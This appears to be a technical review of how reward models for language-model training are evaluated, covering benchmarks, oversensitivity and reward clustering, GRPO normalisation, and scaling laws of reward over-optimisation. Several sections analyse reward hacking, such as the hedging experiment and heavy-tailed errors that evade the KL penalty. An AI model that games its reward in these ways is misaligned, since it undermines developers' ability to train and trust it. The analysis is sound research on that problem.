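Most of these benchmarks use responses from many different models. During training, a reward model has to compare responses from a single policy, which tend to be much more alike. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) comes closer to that situation. It takes 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers and samples 32 responses to each from one model. The reward model has to score the correct responses above the incorrect ones.

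In 2024, the best reward model ordered 69% of these pairs correctly, and most others scored between 56% and 64%. None scored above 59% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wang, He and colleagues report 75.1% for a newer Skywork-Reward-V2 model based on Qwen3. The same model picks the right response out of four on RewardBench 2 about 78% of the time, although guessing would succeed only 25% of the time there, compared with 50% on pairs. Correct and incorrect answers from the same model are evidently hard to tell apart. Annotator disagreement can't explain this, because a program or an answer key determines which answers are correct.

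Frick and colleagues also collected 16,038 human votes on pairs of chatbot responses, and included a baseline that always prefers the longer response. On difficult prompts, this baseline agreed with 59.8% of the votes and beat five of the 13 reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. On the questions with checkable answers, it was right only 46% of the time. Matching people's votes is therefore a different skill from recognising correct answers, and a reward model can get a respectable score on the first with a crude rule.

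Errors are most common where a reward model's ranking is least certain. Wang, He and colleagues' model draws 32 scores for each response from a learned distribution, so the overlap between two responses' scores shows how uncertain the comparison is. On *RMB*'s helpfulness pairs, its accuracy was 80.8% overall and 88.1% after the researchers excluded the 30% of pairs with the most overlap. This implies an accuracy of about 64% on the excluded pairs.

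### Does a higher score lead to a better policy?

A reward model's RewardBench 2 score usually predicts how well it chooses responses in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it chose was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak open model trained only to imitate examples. They also tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice revealed little about the reward model. The 0.87 therefore applies to responses that vary a lot in quality.

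Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu policy using PPO with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
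| Three from the same lineage, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Two from the policy's lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the first row, reward models whose benchmark scores spanned 19 points produced policies that performed almost the same. The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results, but they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues gave no correlation for PPO, but one calculated from their results is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models. This positive correlation depends entirely on the three reward models with reversed labels. Without them, the correlation is about −0.72, because the highest-scoring reward models come from a different lineage than the policy.

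Lineage here includes later training as well as the base model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT share a base model and differ only in later training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, but did not test whether this causes the poor PPO results. The Llama-based reward models ranked Tulu's original responses well enough in best-of-16, so the problem probably starts once PPO moves the policy towards new kinds of response. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the finished reward model.

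Frick and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people as the final judges. Nine reward models each picked preferred and rejected responses from 16 samples per prompt. For each set of choices, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. After 12,190 votes, the copy trained on the choices of ArmoRM, the early leader on RewardBench, came fifth of nine. Four copies scored slightly below the untrained model, although the differences were within the margin of error.

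Accuracy on the human votes predicted these results better than the other measures did. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest kinds of prompt was a better predictor than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area, however good the reward model is elsewhere. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only nine reward models.

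Some researchers have even reported that extra accuracy can do harm. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained language models to answer questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. These reward models used Longformer, a 2020 network that is tiny by current standards. Malik and colleagues' larger experiment supports a milder version of the claim. The best policy came from a reward model with a modest score of 55.6, but the nine policies in that group finished within 1.2 points of each other. Once a reward model suits the policy and is reasonably accurate, further accuracy on a general benchmark seems to matter little. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how fast a policy learns.

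### Good against excellent

Most of these tests compare right answers with wrong ones, because those are the labels researchers can be sure of. A policy that already gets most answers right needs a reward model that can tell a good response from an excellent one, and there is much less evidence on how well reward models do this.

*RMB* comes closer than most benchmarks to testing choices between close responses. It used GPT-4 to rate responses on a five-point scale and kept only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points. The best judge in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the more helpful response in 83.8% of pairs. But people agreed with GPT-4's ratings on only about 75% of a sample, so a score in the eighties partly reflects agreement with GPT-4.

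*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of good responses that differ in how well they suit a particular user. Human raters gave even the rejected responses an average of at least 4.3 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right at most 75.9% of the time in any subject area. Skywork-Reward-V2 8B averaged about 69% across the three areas, slightly less than InternLM2-7B, an older reward model that scores 31 points lower on RewardBench 2. Skywork's advantage in spotting wrong answers did not carry over to this test. The test is somewhat unfair to the reward models, which were not given the user's profile and could only guess what that person wanted.

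*IF-RewardBench* (2026) does not have this information gap. Judges rank several responses to the same set of instructions and are scored by Kendall correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs are in the right order. People reached 0.755, or about 88% of pairs, so the right order is usually clear to a careful reader. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609, or about 80%. Every dedicated reward model scored below 0.2, or 60% of pairs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues list Skywork-Reward-V2 8B at 0.133, or about 57%. The judges' rankings also became less accurate as response quality rose.

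## Are the scores too coarse or too fine?

Two criticisms of reward models seem to contradict each other. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to an "inability to reliably distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones", which suggests the scores are too coarse. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found that popular reward models give different scores to equally good responses, which suggests the scores are too fine.

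A bathroom scale that displays grams but is accurate only to within a kilogram could be called both too fine and too coarse. It would almost never show the same number for two people of equal weight, and it would often show the lighter of two people of similar weight as heavier. Reward models seem to combine fine resolution with large errors in the same way.

### Two ways to misjudge a pair

Suppose a user asks who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2023, and a reward model scores three responses.

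| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| "Carlos Alcaraz." | 14 |
| "The winner was Carlos Alcaraz." | 9 |
| "Novak Djokovic." | −6 |

Alcaraz won, so the first two responses are right and about equally useful. Viswanathan and colleagues use separate measures for unequal and equal pairs. Discriminative ability is how often a reward model scores the better of two unequal responses higher. It is 100% here because both right responses outscore the wrong one. Specificity is how often the model gives equally good responses the same score. It is 0% here because the scores of the only equal pair differ by 5. Oversensitivity is the complement of specificity, so it is 100%.

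A network that returns decimals almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so both measures need a tolerance. In their main test, the researchers treated two scores as equal if they differed by less than a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt. The spread in the Wimbledon example is 20 points, so the tolerance is 2, and the gap of 5 still counts as a difference.

Ordinary accuracy combines the two measures:

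accuracy = discriminative ability × share of unequal pairs + specificity × share of equal pairs.

Most benchmarks contain only pairs in which one response is better, so the second term is zero. A reward model can then reach 100% accuracy no matter how it scores equally good responses.

### What four reward models do with equal answers

RewardBench 2 is an exception because its Ties domain has 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", that each have several right answers. Viswanathan and colleagues used it to test four reward models.

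| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

All four models nearly always scored right answers above wrong ones, but they gave equal answers clearly different scores more than half the time.

The specificity figures depend on which answers are treated as equal. The researchers assumed that all right answers to a question are equally good, which seems safe for colours of the rainbow, and that all wrong answers are equally bad, which is more doubtful. "Pink" is arguably a better wrong answer than "Tuesday", yet a reward model that scores it higher loses specificity. Exact equality is also much rarer in essays or advice, and HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators often preferred one of two responses they had rated equally. The Ties results therefore show that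 reward models are oversensitive on short factual questions, but not how oversensitive they are elsewhere.

Malik and colleagues, who built the benchmark, score this domain more leniently. Sixty per cent of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The other 40% depends on whether the smallest lead of a right answer over a wrong one exceeds the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. A reward model can pass both tests while scoring "red" well above "green", provided that every wrong answer trails the right ones by an even larger margin. Viswanathan and colleagues object that reinforcement learning compares each score with a baseline, so the policy also learns from the gap between "red" and "green".

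### Why a perfect ranking can still be oversensitive

Viswanathan and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every unequal pair correctly and still be highly oversensitive. In the simplest case, each response is either right or wrong, and

score = true value + error.

Let the true value be 10 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones, and let the error be equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5. Wrong responses then score between −5 and 5, and right ones between 5 and 15. The ranges do not overlap, so every right response outscores every wrong one. But two right responses can differ by anything up to 10 points, and on average they differ by 3.3, a third of the step between wrong and right. If the tolerance is a fraction ε of that step,

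specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)².

A tolerance of 1 point (ε = 0.1) gives a specificity of only 19%. Scores here span 20 points, so a tolerance of a tenth of the range would be 2 points. Specificity would then be 36% and discriminative ability 98%, close to the values measured in real reward models.

The proof assumes that the error is never larger than half a step in quality, so a worse response can never score above a better one. This is roughly true for easy prompts, such as asking for a colour of the rainbow, but not for harder ones, such as those with precise instructions, where even the best reward models often score a wrong response highest.

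### How both complaints can be true

The researchers also analysed errors that follow a normal distribution and so have no upper limit. This version can produce both complaints from a single source of error. Suppose each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the true values of two responses differ by g points, the chance that the better one gets the higher score is

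Φ(g / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table applies this formula and adds the average gap between the two scores, whichever is higher.

| True difference | Average gap between the scores | Better response scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | (neither is better) |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 64% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 76% |
| 4 | 4.00 | 99.8% |

The row with a difference of 4 resembles a right answer against a wrong one, and the reward model almost never ranks such a pair wrongly. The row with a difference of 0.5 might be an excellent response against a great one, and the model gets more than a third of such pairs wrong. The average score gap in that row is almost the same as for two equal responses, so a gap of about 1 point does little to show whether two responses really differ.

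The scores are fine-grained enough to separate almost every pair, but small differences between them do not reliably track quality. This resolves the contradiction and also fits Skywork-Reward-V2 8B's results, which are strong on off-topic and unsafe responses but weak on complex instructions.

Real errors differ from this model because a Bradley-Terry reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, rather than drawing a new error at each scoring. If the reward model overrates a certain phrase, the error recurs wherever the phrase appears, and a policy can learn to use the phrase.

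### How GRPO enlarges small differences

Small errors in the scores can have large effects on training because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale of the scores. Scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03 train the policy exactly as 0, 1, 2 and 3 do, because both groups get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

In practice the match is not quite exact, because the denominator in GRPO includes a small constant to prevent division by zero (*OR Else*, 2026). The constant has a noticeable effect only when the scores are almost identical. If it were 0.0001, the advantages in the first group would shrink by less than 1%.

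The Wimbledon example shows when this does harm. With scores of 14, 9 and −6, the advantages are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. Both right responses become more likely, though one gets a stronger push than it should. If the policy improves and all three responses name Alcaraz, with scores of 14, 11 and 9, the advantages become 1.30, −0.16 and −1.14. Training now pushes against the right answer that scored 9 because of its wording alone, about as strongly as it pushed against the wrong answer before.

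With only two responses per group, the division removes everything except which score is higher. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that this can change the direction of training as well as its strength. In its example, three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The average reward is 1.33, so training on the unscaled rewards makes the middle response less likely. If GRPO draws them two at a time, the middle response beats the worst as often as it loses to the best. Each win counts as much as each loss, so the middle response's probability does not change on average.

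Other papers have studied how dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards affects noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimate of which way to move the policy. The bound is proportional to the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the rewards for a given prompt, so halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples the bound if the noise stays the same. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes a similar argument for Bradley-Terry scores and reports that leaving out the division improved results when rewards were continuous and noisy. Leaving it out made little difference on maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1, where none of the differences between rewards came from noise.

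*ArenaRL* (2026) connects this to the complaint that scores are too coarse. As a policy improves, its responses become similar in quality, and the judge's scores no longer show which is best. The remaining score differences come largely from things like response length, and GRPO scales them up. The paper calls this "discriminative collapse". Its judge is a language model that writes out a score, so some of the noise is random variation between scorings of the same response. A Bradley-Terry model doesn't have that randomness, but a bias toward longer responses would cause the same problem.

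*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, argues in favor of the division because it preserves a reliable training signal when rewards are sparse. Even extreme amplification need not ruin training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of people who had named the recommended item. If one list in a group of eight contained an item that one person in 40 had named, and the other lists contained no hits, that list received the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. The paper describes this 40-fold amplification as a worst case. One run with this reward diverged, its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But another model trained successfully after the researchers added a control on length, and dividing within each group helped it.

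Replacing scores with comparisons does not remove the amplification. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied image generators whose scores rose during training while their pictures became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another. They attributed this to an "illusory advantage" created by dividing tightly clustered scores by a small standard deviation. Their method compares every pair of images in a group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward, which reduced these effects and improved the overall result on their own benchmark by 5.84%. But if the comparisons rank four images from best to worst, the win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give the same advantages as scores of 3.03, 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00. The improvement therefore probably came from ordering similar images more reliably, which the researchers also expected direct comparison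 to do.

### Training a policy to hedge

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether a minor preference in a reward model can take over training. They chose a preference for hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe", which are easy to count. They sampled responses to instructions that a program can check and built two kinds of preference pair. In the main kind, only one response followed the instruction, and both had the same tone. In the secondary kind, the responses were equally correct or incorrect, and the label favoured the hedged one.

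They then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on two mixtures, one with 10% secondary pairs and the other with 20%, and trained policies against those models. The policies became better at following instructions at first, but got worse as training continued, even with the 10% mixture. With the 20% mixture, they also hedged more and more at the expense of correctness. One prompt was a riddle about a place that is easy to get into but hard to get out of. After 32 training steps, the policy answered that it was most likely a casino, but possibly a nightclub or a bar. By step 112, it repeatedly inserted "possibly" into its explanation.

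When the researchers grouped similar scores together before training, the policy hedged less and kept more of its ability to follow instructions. It answered the riddle with only "a casino", hedged mildly in the explanation, and did not change its answer between steps 64 and 112. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with the 10% mixture but failed badly with the 20% mixture, possibly because it removed more of the reward for correctness than of the reward for hedging.

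The experiment shows that a policy can exploit a preference that appears in only a small share of the training data. It is weaker evidence that reward models develop such preferences without support in the labels, because every secondary label favored the hedged response. If judges really preferred hedging that consistently, a wide score gap would be correct under the Bradley-Terry formula. The result is an error only because the researchers chose to treat hedging as irrelevant. Real preference data may well contain similar patterns, but their size is usually unknown.

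### Grouping scores that are probably equal

The method that Viswanathan and colleagues used to reduce hedging is called reward clustering. It works with an existing reward model and requires no further training of that model. For each group of responses to a prompt, it takes four steps:

1. Score each response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout, and the variation between the four scores gives a rough measure of the model's uncertainty.
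2. For each pair of responses, estimate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen width Δ, assuming normally distributed errors.
3. Merge responses into clusters, keeping a cluster only if that probability is above a chosen threshold for every pair in it.
4. Rank the clusters by their average score and give every response in a cluster the same whole-number reward.

If g is the gap between two scores and v is the square root of the sum of their variances, the probability in step 2 is

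Φ((Δ − g) / v) − Φ((−Δ − g) / v).

For the Skywork models, the researchers set Δ to 10 and the threshold to 0.8. Suppose each score in the first Wimbledon group has a standard deviation of 2, so that v is about 2.83. The two right answers are 5 points apart and have a 96% probability of being within 10 points of each other, so they form a cluster. The closer right answer is 15 points above the wrong one, and the probability that those two are within 10 points is 4%. The scores of 14, 9 and −6 therefore become rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and GRPO reinforces both right answers equally. In the group where every response names Alcaraz, all three receive the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy's preference between wordings doesn't change.

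If scores followed the Bradley-Terry formula, judges would prefer the higher-scoring of two responses 10 points apart more than 99.99% of the time, yet clustering with a width of 10 can treat the two as equal. This agrees with the earlier evidence that training without ties makes gaps far too wide. It also means that the formula can't be used to choose a suitable width. The researchers chose theirs with just 13 handwritten prompts, and used widths of 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

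The table shows the effect of clustering on the Ties questions. The last column is the benchmark's own accuracy measure, the share of questions on which every right answer outscored every wrong one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All right answers above all wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4% | 42.4 → 52.5% | 99.0 → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0% | 45.2 → 50.4% | 88.2 → 67.7% |
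| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6% | 41.4 → 78.5% | 83.3 → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4% | 35.4 → 56.0% | 68.6 → 36.3% |

Specificity rose for every model, but the Skywork models still separated about half of the equal pairs. Accuracy on the benchmark fell sharply because a model fails a question if even one wrong answer is in the same cluster as a right one.

Clustering scores can be worthwhile even though it loses some correct orderings, because it also turns some wrong orderings into ties. Suppose the true values of a right and a wrong answer are two standard deviations of error apart. The right answer originally scores higher 92% of the time and lower 8% of the time. If a threshold midway between the true values reduces each score to 0 or 1, the right answer scores higher 71% of the time, ties 27% of the time and scores lower only 2.5% of the time. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that, with normally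 distributed errors, such a threshold raises the average of discriminative ability and specificity for any level of noise and any tolerance smaller than the step between right and wrong.

That average gives the two measures equal weight. If few pairs of responses are really equal in quality, the lost orderings should count for more than they do in the average. The proof also assumes that responses are either right or wrong and that the threshold is in the ideal place. In the version with bounded errors, a threshold halfway between the scores of right and wrong answers removes oversensitivity, but one in the middle of the right answers' scores would separate half of all pairs of equally right answers.

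### Does clustering produce better policies?

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using GRPO, with eight responses per group. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from datasets of maths and precise instructions, and half from real chatbot conversations. The reward models supplied all the rewards, even for prompts with checkable answers. The researchers did three training runs for each combination of reward model (four in total), KL penalty strength (two levels) and clustering (with or without). They tested the policies on IFEval (instructions that a program can check), GSM8K (school maths) and MATH (competition maths).

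In 10 of the 24 resulting comparisons, clustering improved the result by more than one standard deviation. The other 14 showed no significant difference. One standard deviation across three runs is a loose threshold, so chance alone could produce some of the improvements. But chance should also have produced some significant losses, and there were none. The comparisons are not independent, since they come from eight training set-ups with three tests each.

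Some gains were small. On MATH with the stronger KL penalty, clustering raised the score from 51.9 to 52.6 with Skywork V1 and from 48.5 to 49.0 with GRM. The untrained model scored 47.2. With Skywork V2, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one of the three clustered runs began answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. The researchers count the drop as not significant because the results varied so much between runs. They note that the same failure occurred without clustering. It would take more runs to show that clustering does not make the failure more common.

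Skywork V2 gained least from clustering overall, possibly because a better reward model makes fewer errors for clustering to remove. This fits the theory, which predicts that the benefit disappears as the scores become perfect. All the training used one base model and one algorithm. Clustering might help less with an algorithm that does not divide by the group's standard deviation, because such an algorithm would amplify small differences less. The extra scoring also made training about 15% slower.

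Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that oversensitivity may explain why some very accurate reward models produce poor policies when used for training. Oversensitivity could be part of the cause, but it does not obviously explain the results of Malik and colleagues, where the outcome of training depended on whether the reward model and the policy shared a lineage.

Clustering also cannot provide the finer distinctions that Zhang and colleagues want. If an excellent response and a great one fall within the same cluster, they receive the same reward, so the reward does not train the policy to favor the excellent one. Narrower clusters would separate them, but the rewards would also reflect more differences unrelated to quality. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that clustering may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach.

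## How do errors in the score turn into reward hacking?

In the hedging experiment, the policy became better at following instructions before it became worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and most later work on over-optimisation builds on their experimental design.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation requires reliable estimates of true quality at many points in many training runs, which would take an enormous number of human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies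 against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is the rate at which the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to the starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

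For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N. It equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula implies an infinitely steep improvement at the start, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

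Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, while four times as much data helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved without raising the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

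They also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons during a run. If a and b stay constant, k rounds add b·d·log k to the final gain, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

Gao and colleagues' curves don't measure reward hacking that comes from labeling mistakes, because the gold reward model labels every pair in line with its own scores. People sometimes prefer the worse response, and a policy trained on human preferences can exploit those mistakes too.

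### Newer tests of the curves

The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. *RePO* (2025) replaced the KL divergence with the average reward gap during training, and the formula still fitted. But a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many hump-shaped results, so a good fit is weak evidence of what causes the decline.

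Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gains depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their simplified model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that a policy at KL divergence K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The data set another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. Together,

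gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p at 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data buys a 38% higher ceiling. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further brings no benefit.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment shows steeply diminishing returns but barely distinguishes the two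 logarithmic rules. The pattern held when they sampled the labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them.

The theory probably understates what data can do, because it assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas real reward models generalise to new text. The experiments covered only selecting and reweighting existing responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave training a policy to future work.

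### Why the winner is usually overrated

Even a reward model whose errors average zero will overrate the responses it ranks highest. Suppose again that each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A response can score high because it is good or because its error is large and positive, and the top-scoring response in a big sample has usually benefited from both.

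| Responses sampled | Average score of the winner | Its true quality | Its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Half of the winning response's score is error because half of the variance in the scores is error. If the errors had three times the variance of true quality, only a quarter of the winning score would reflect true quality. Auction buyers have the same problem, since the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

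Gao and colleagues proved that with normal, independent errors, the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward, so the highest-scoring response still improves on average as the sample grows. With errors of this kind, the proxy reward overestimates the gold reward, but they cannot cause the decline in gold reward seen in the experiments. Gao and colleagues attributed that decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where a pattern that used to indicate quality, such as length, no longer does.

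*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-N depends more on the top of the score distribution as N grows. The chance that the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for 16 samples, 47% for 64, and almost 100% for 1,000. The paper also proves that the average quality of the selected response can fall as N grows only if, somewhere in the distribution, quality falls as the score rises. If this happens only in the top percentile, a reward model can look accurate on ordinary pairs and still fail when N is large.

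### Errors at the top cost the most

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty similarly concentrates probability on high-scoring responses. Zhang and colleagues analysed the policy that training would produce at its optimum, where a response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Here r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty.

They assumed that the true quality of the starting policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response of quality 0.8 is then better than 80% of the starting policy's responses, so average quality is also the win rate against the starting policy, which itself scores 0.5. They let the reward model put responses in the wrong order but kept its scores evenly spread between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, the trained policy produces responses with score u at a density of

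p(u) = e^(u/β) / (β(e^(1/β) − 1)),

and if q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u,

win rate = ∫ q(u) p(u) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The KL divergence depends only on p(u), so it is the same no matter which responses the reward model ranks wrongly. For small β it is about log(1/β) − 1. The win rate does depend on which responses the model ranks wrongly, because p(u) grows exponentially with the score. At β = 0.1, reversing the order of the best tenth of responses lowers the win rate e^9, or about 8,100, times as much as reversing the worst tenth.

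A reward model could rank every response correctly except the top tenth, which it ranks in reverse. The best response then scores 0.9, and one that barely makes the top tenth scores nearly 1. At β = 0.1, where the KL divergence is about 1.3, the win rate is 0.890, compared with 0.900 for a perfect reward model. At β = 0.01, where the KL divergence is about 3.6, the win rate is 0.910 instead of 0.990. The loss grows from 0.01 to 0.08 because at β = 0.01 the policy produces almost nothing outside the misranked tenth.

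Between those two points, the win rate peaks at about 0.925, at a KL divergence of 2.3. It then falls towards 0.90, because the policy converges on the response with the highest score, whose true quality is at the 90th percentile. The win rate of 0.890 at β = 0.1 reflects weak optimisation, not the reversal, since more than a third of the policy's responses still score below 0.9 at that point.

The example follows the pattern of over-optimisation, but the decline is small. The policy still ends up far better than the starting model and misses only the last part of the possible gain. If the reward model reversed the order of the top fraction c of responses, the policy's win rate against the starting model would approach 1 − c. Training would therefore make the policy worse than the starting model only if more than the top half were reversed. Misjudging excellent and great responses can explain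 lost gains, but not a policy that ends up worse than the starting model.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the opposite case, in which the reward model ranks the top responses correctly and misranks the rest. When the top 10% were ranked correctly, the win rate approached the optimum at moderate KL divergence. When the top 40% were, it was close to the optimum even if the rest were in the worst possible order. They concluded that accuracy among high-quality responses is enough to guide training. However, the calculation assumes that the misranked responses all stay below the top group, so the reward model must also keep bad responses out of that group.

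### One bad response in a thousand

The same formula shows how much the result worsens when a bad response ranks near the top. Suppose a reward model ranks all responses correctly, except that it swaps the best 0.1% with the worst 0.1%.

| β | KL divergence | Perfect reward model | Top tenth reversed | Best and worst 0.1% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| 0.037 | 2.3 | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.936 |
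| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 5.9 | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.367 |

Under light optimisation, the two faulty reward models give nearly the same results. But at β = 0.001, the policy trained with the swap loses to the starting model almost two-thirds of the time, and its win rate approaches zero as β gets smaller.

The more dangerous reward model, the one with the swap, would score higher on an ordinary accuracy test. It ranks 99.6% of random pairs from the starting policy correctly. The model with the reversed top tenth ranks 99.0% correctly, because it is wrong only when both responses are in that tenth.

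The flaw might take a while to surface in a real training run. With eight responses per prompt, as in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiments, an overrated response that makes up 0.1% of the policy's output would appear in about one group in 125. It would then get the highest reward in its group, and training would make it more common.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The highest possible score in that example was 1, but Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed maximum, so the size of rare errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are many thousands of times richer than average, unlike height, which has light tails, so that nobody is even ten times as tall as the average person.

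When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from an enormous error on a response of about average quality, whereas with normal errors it usually comes from high quality and a sizeable error together.

They also make the KL penalty easy to evade. Suppose that the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. If a policy produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 15 points. The KL divergence is only about

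0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.16.

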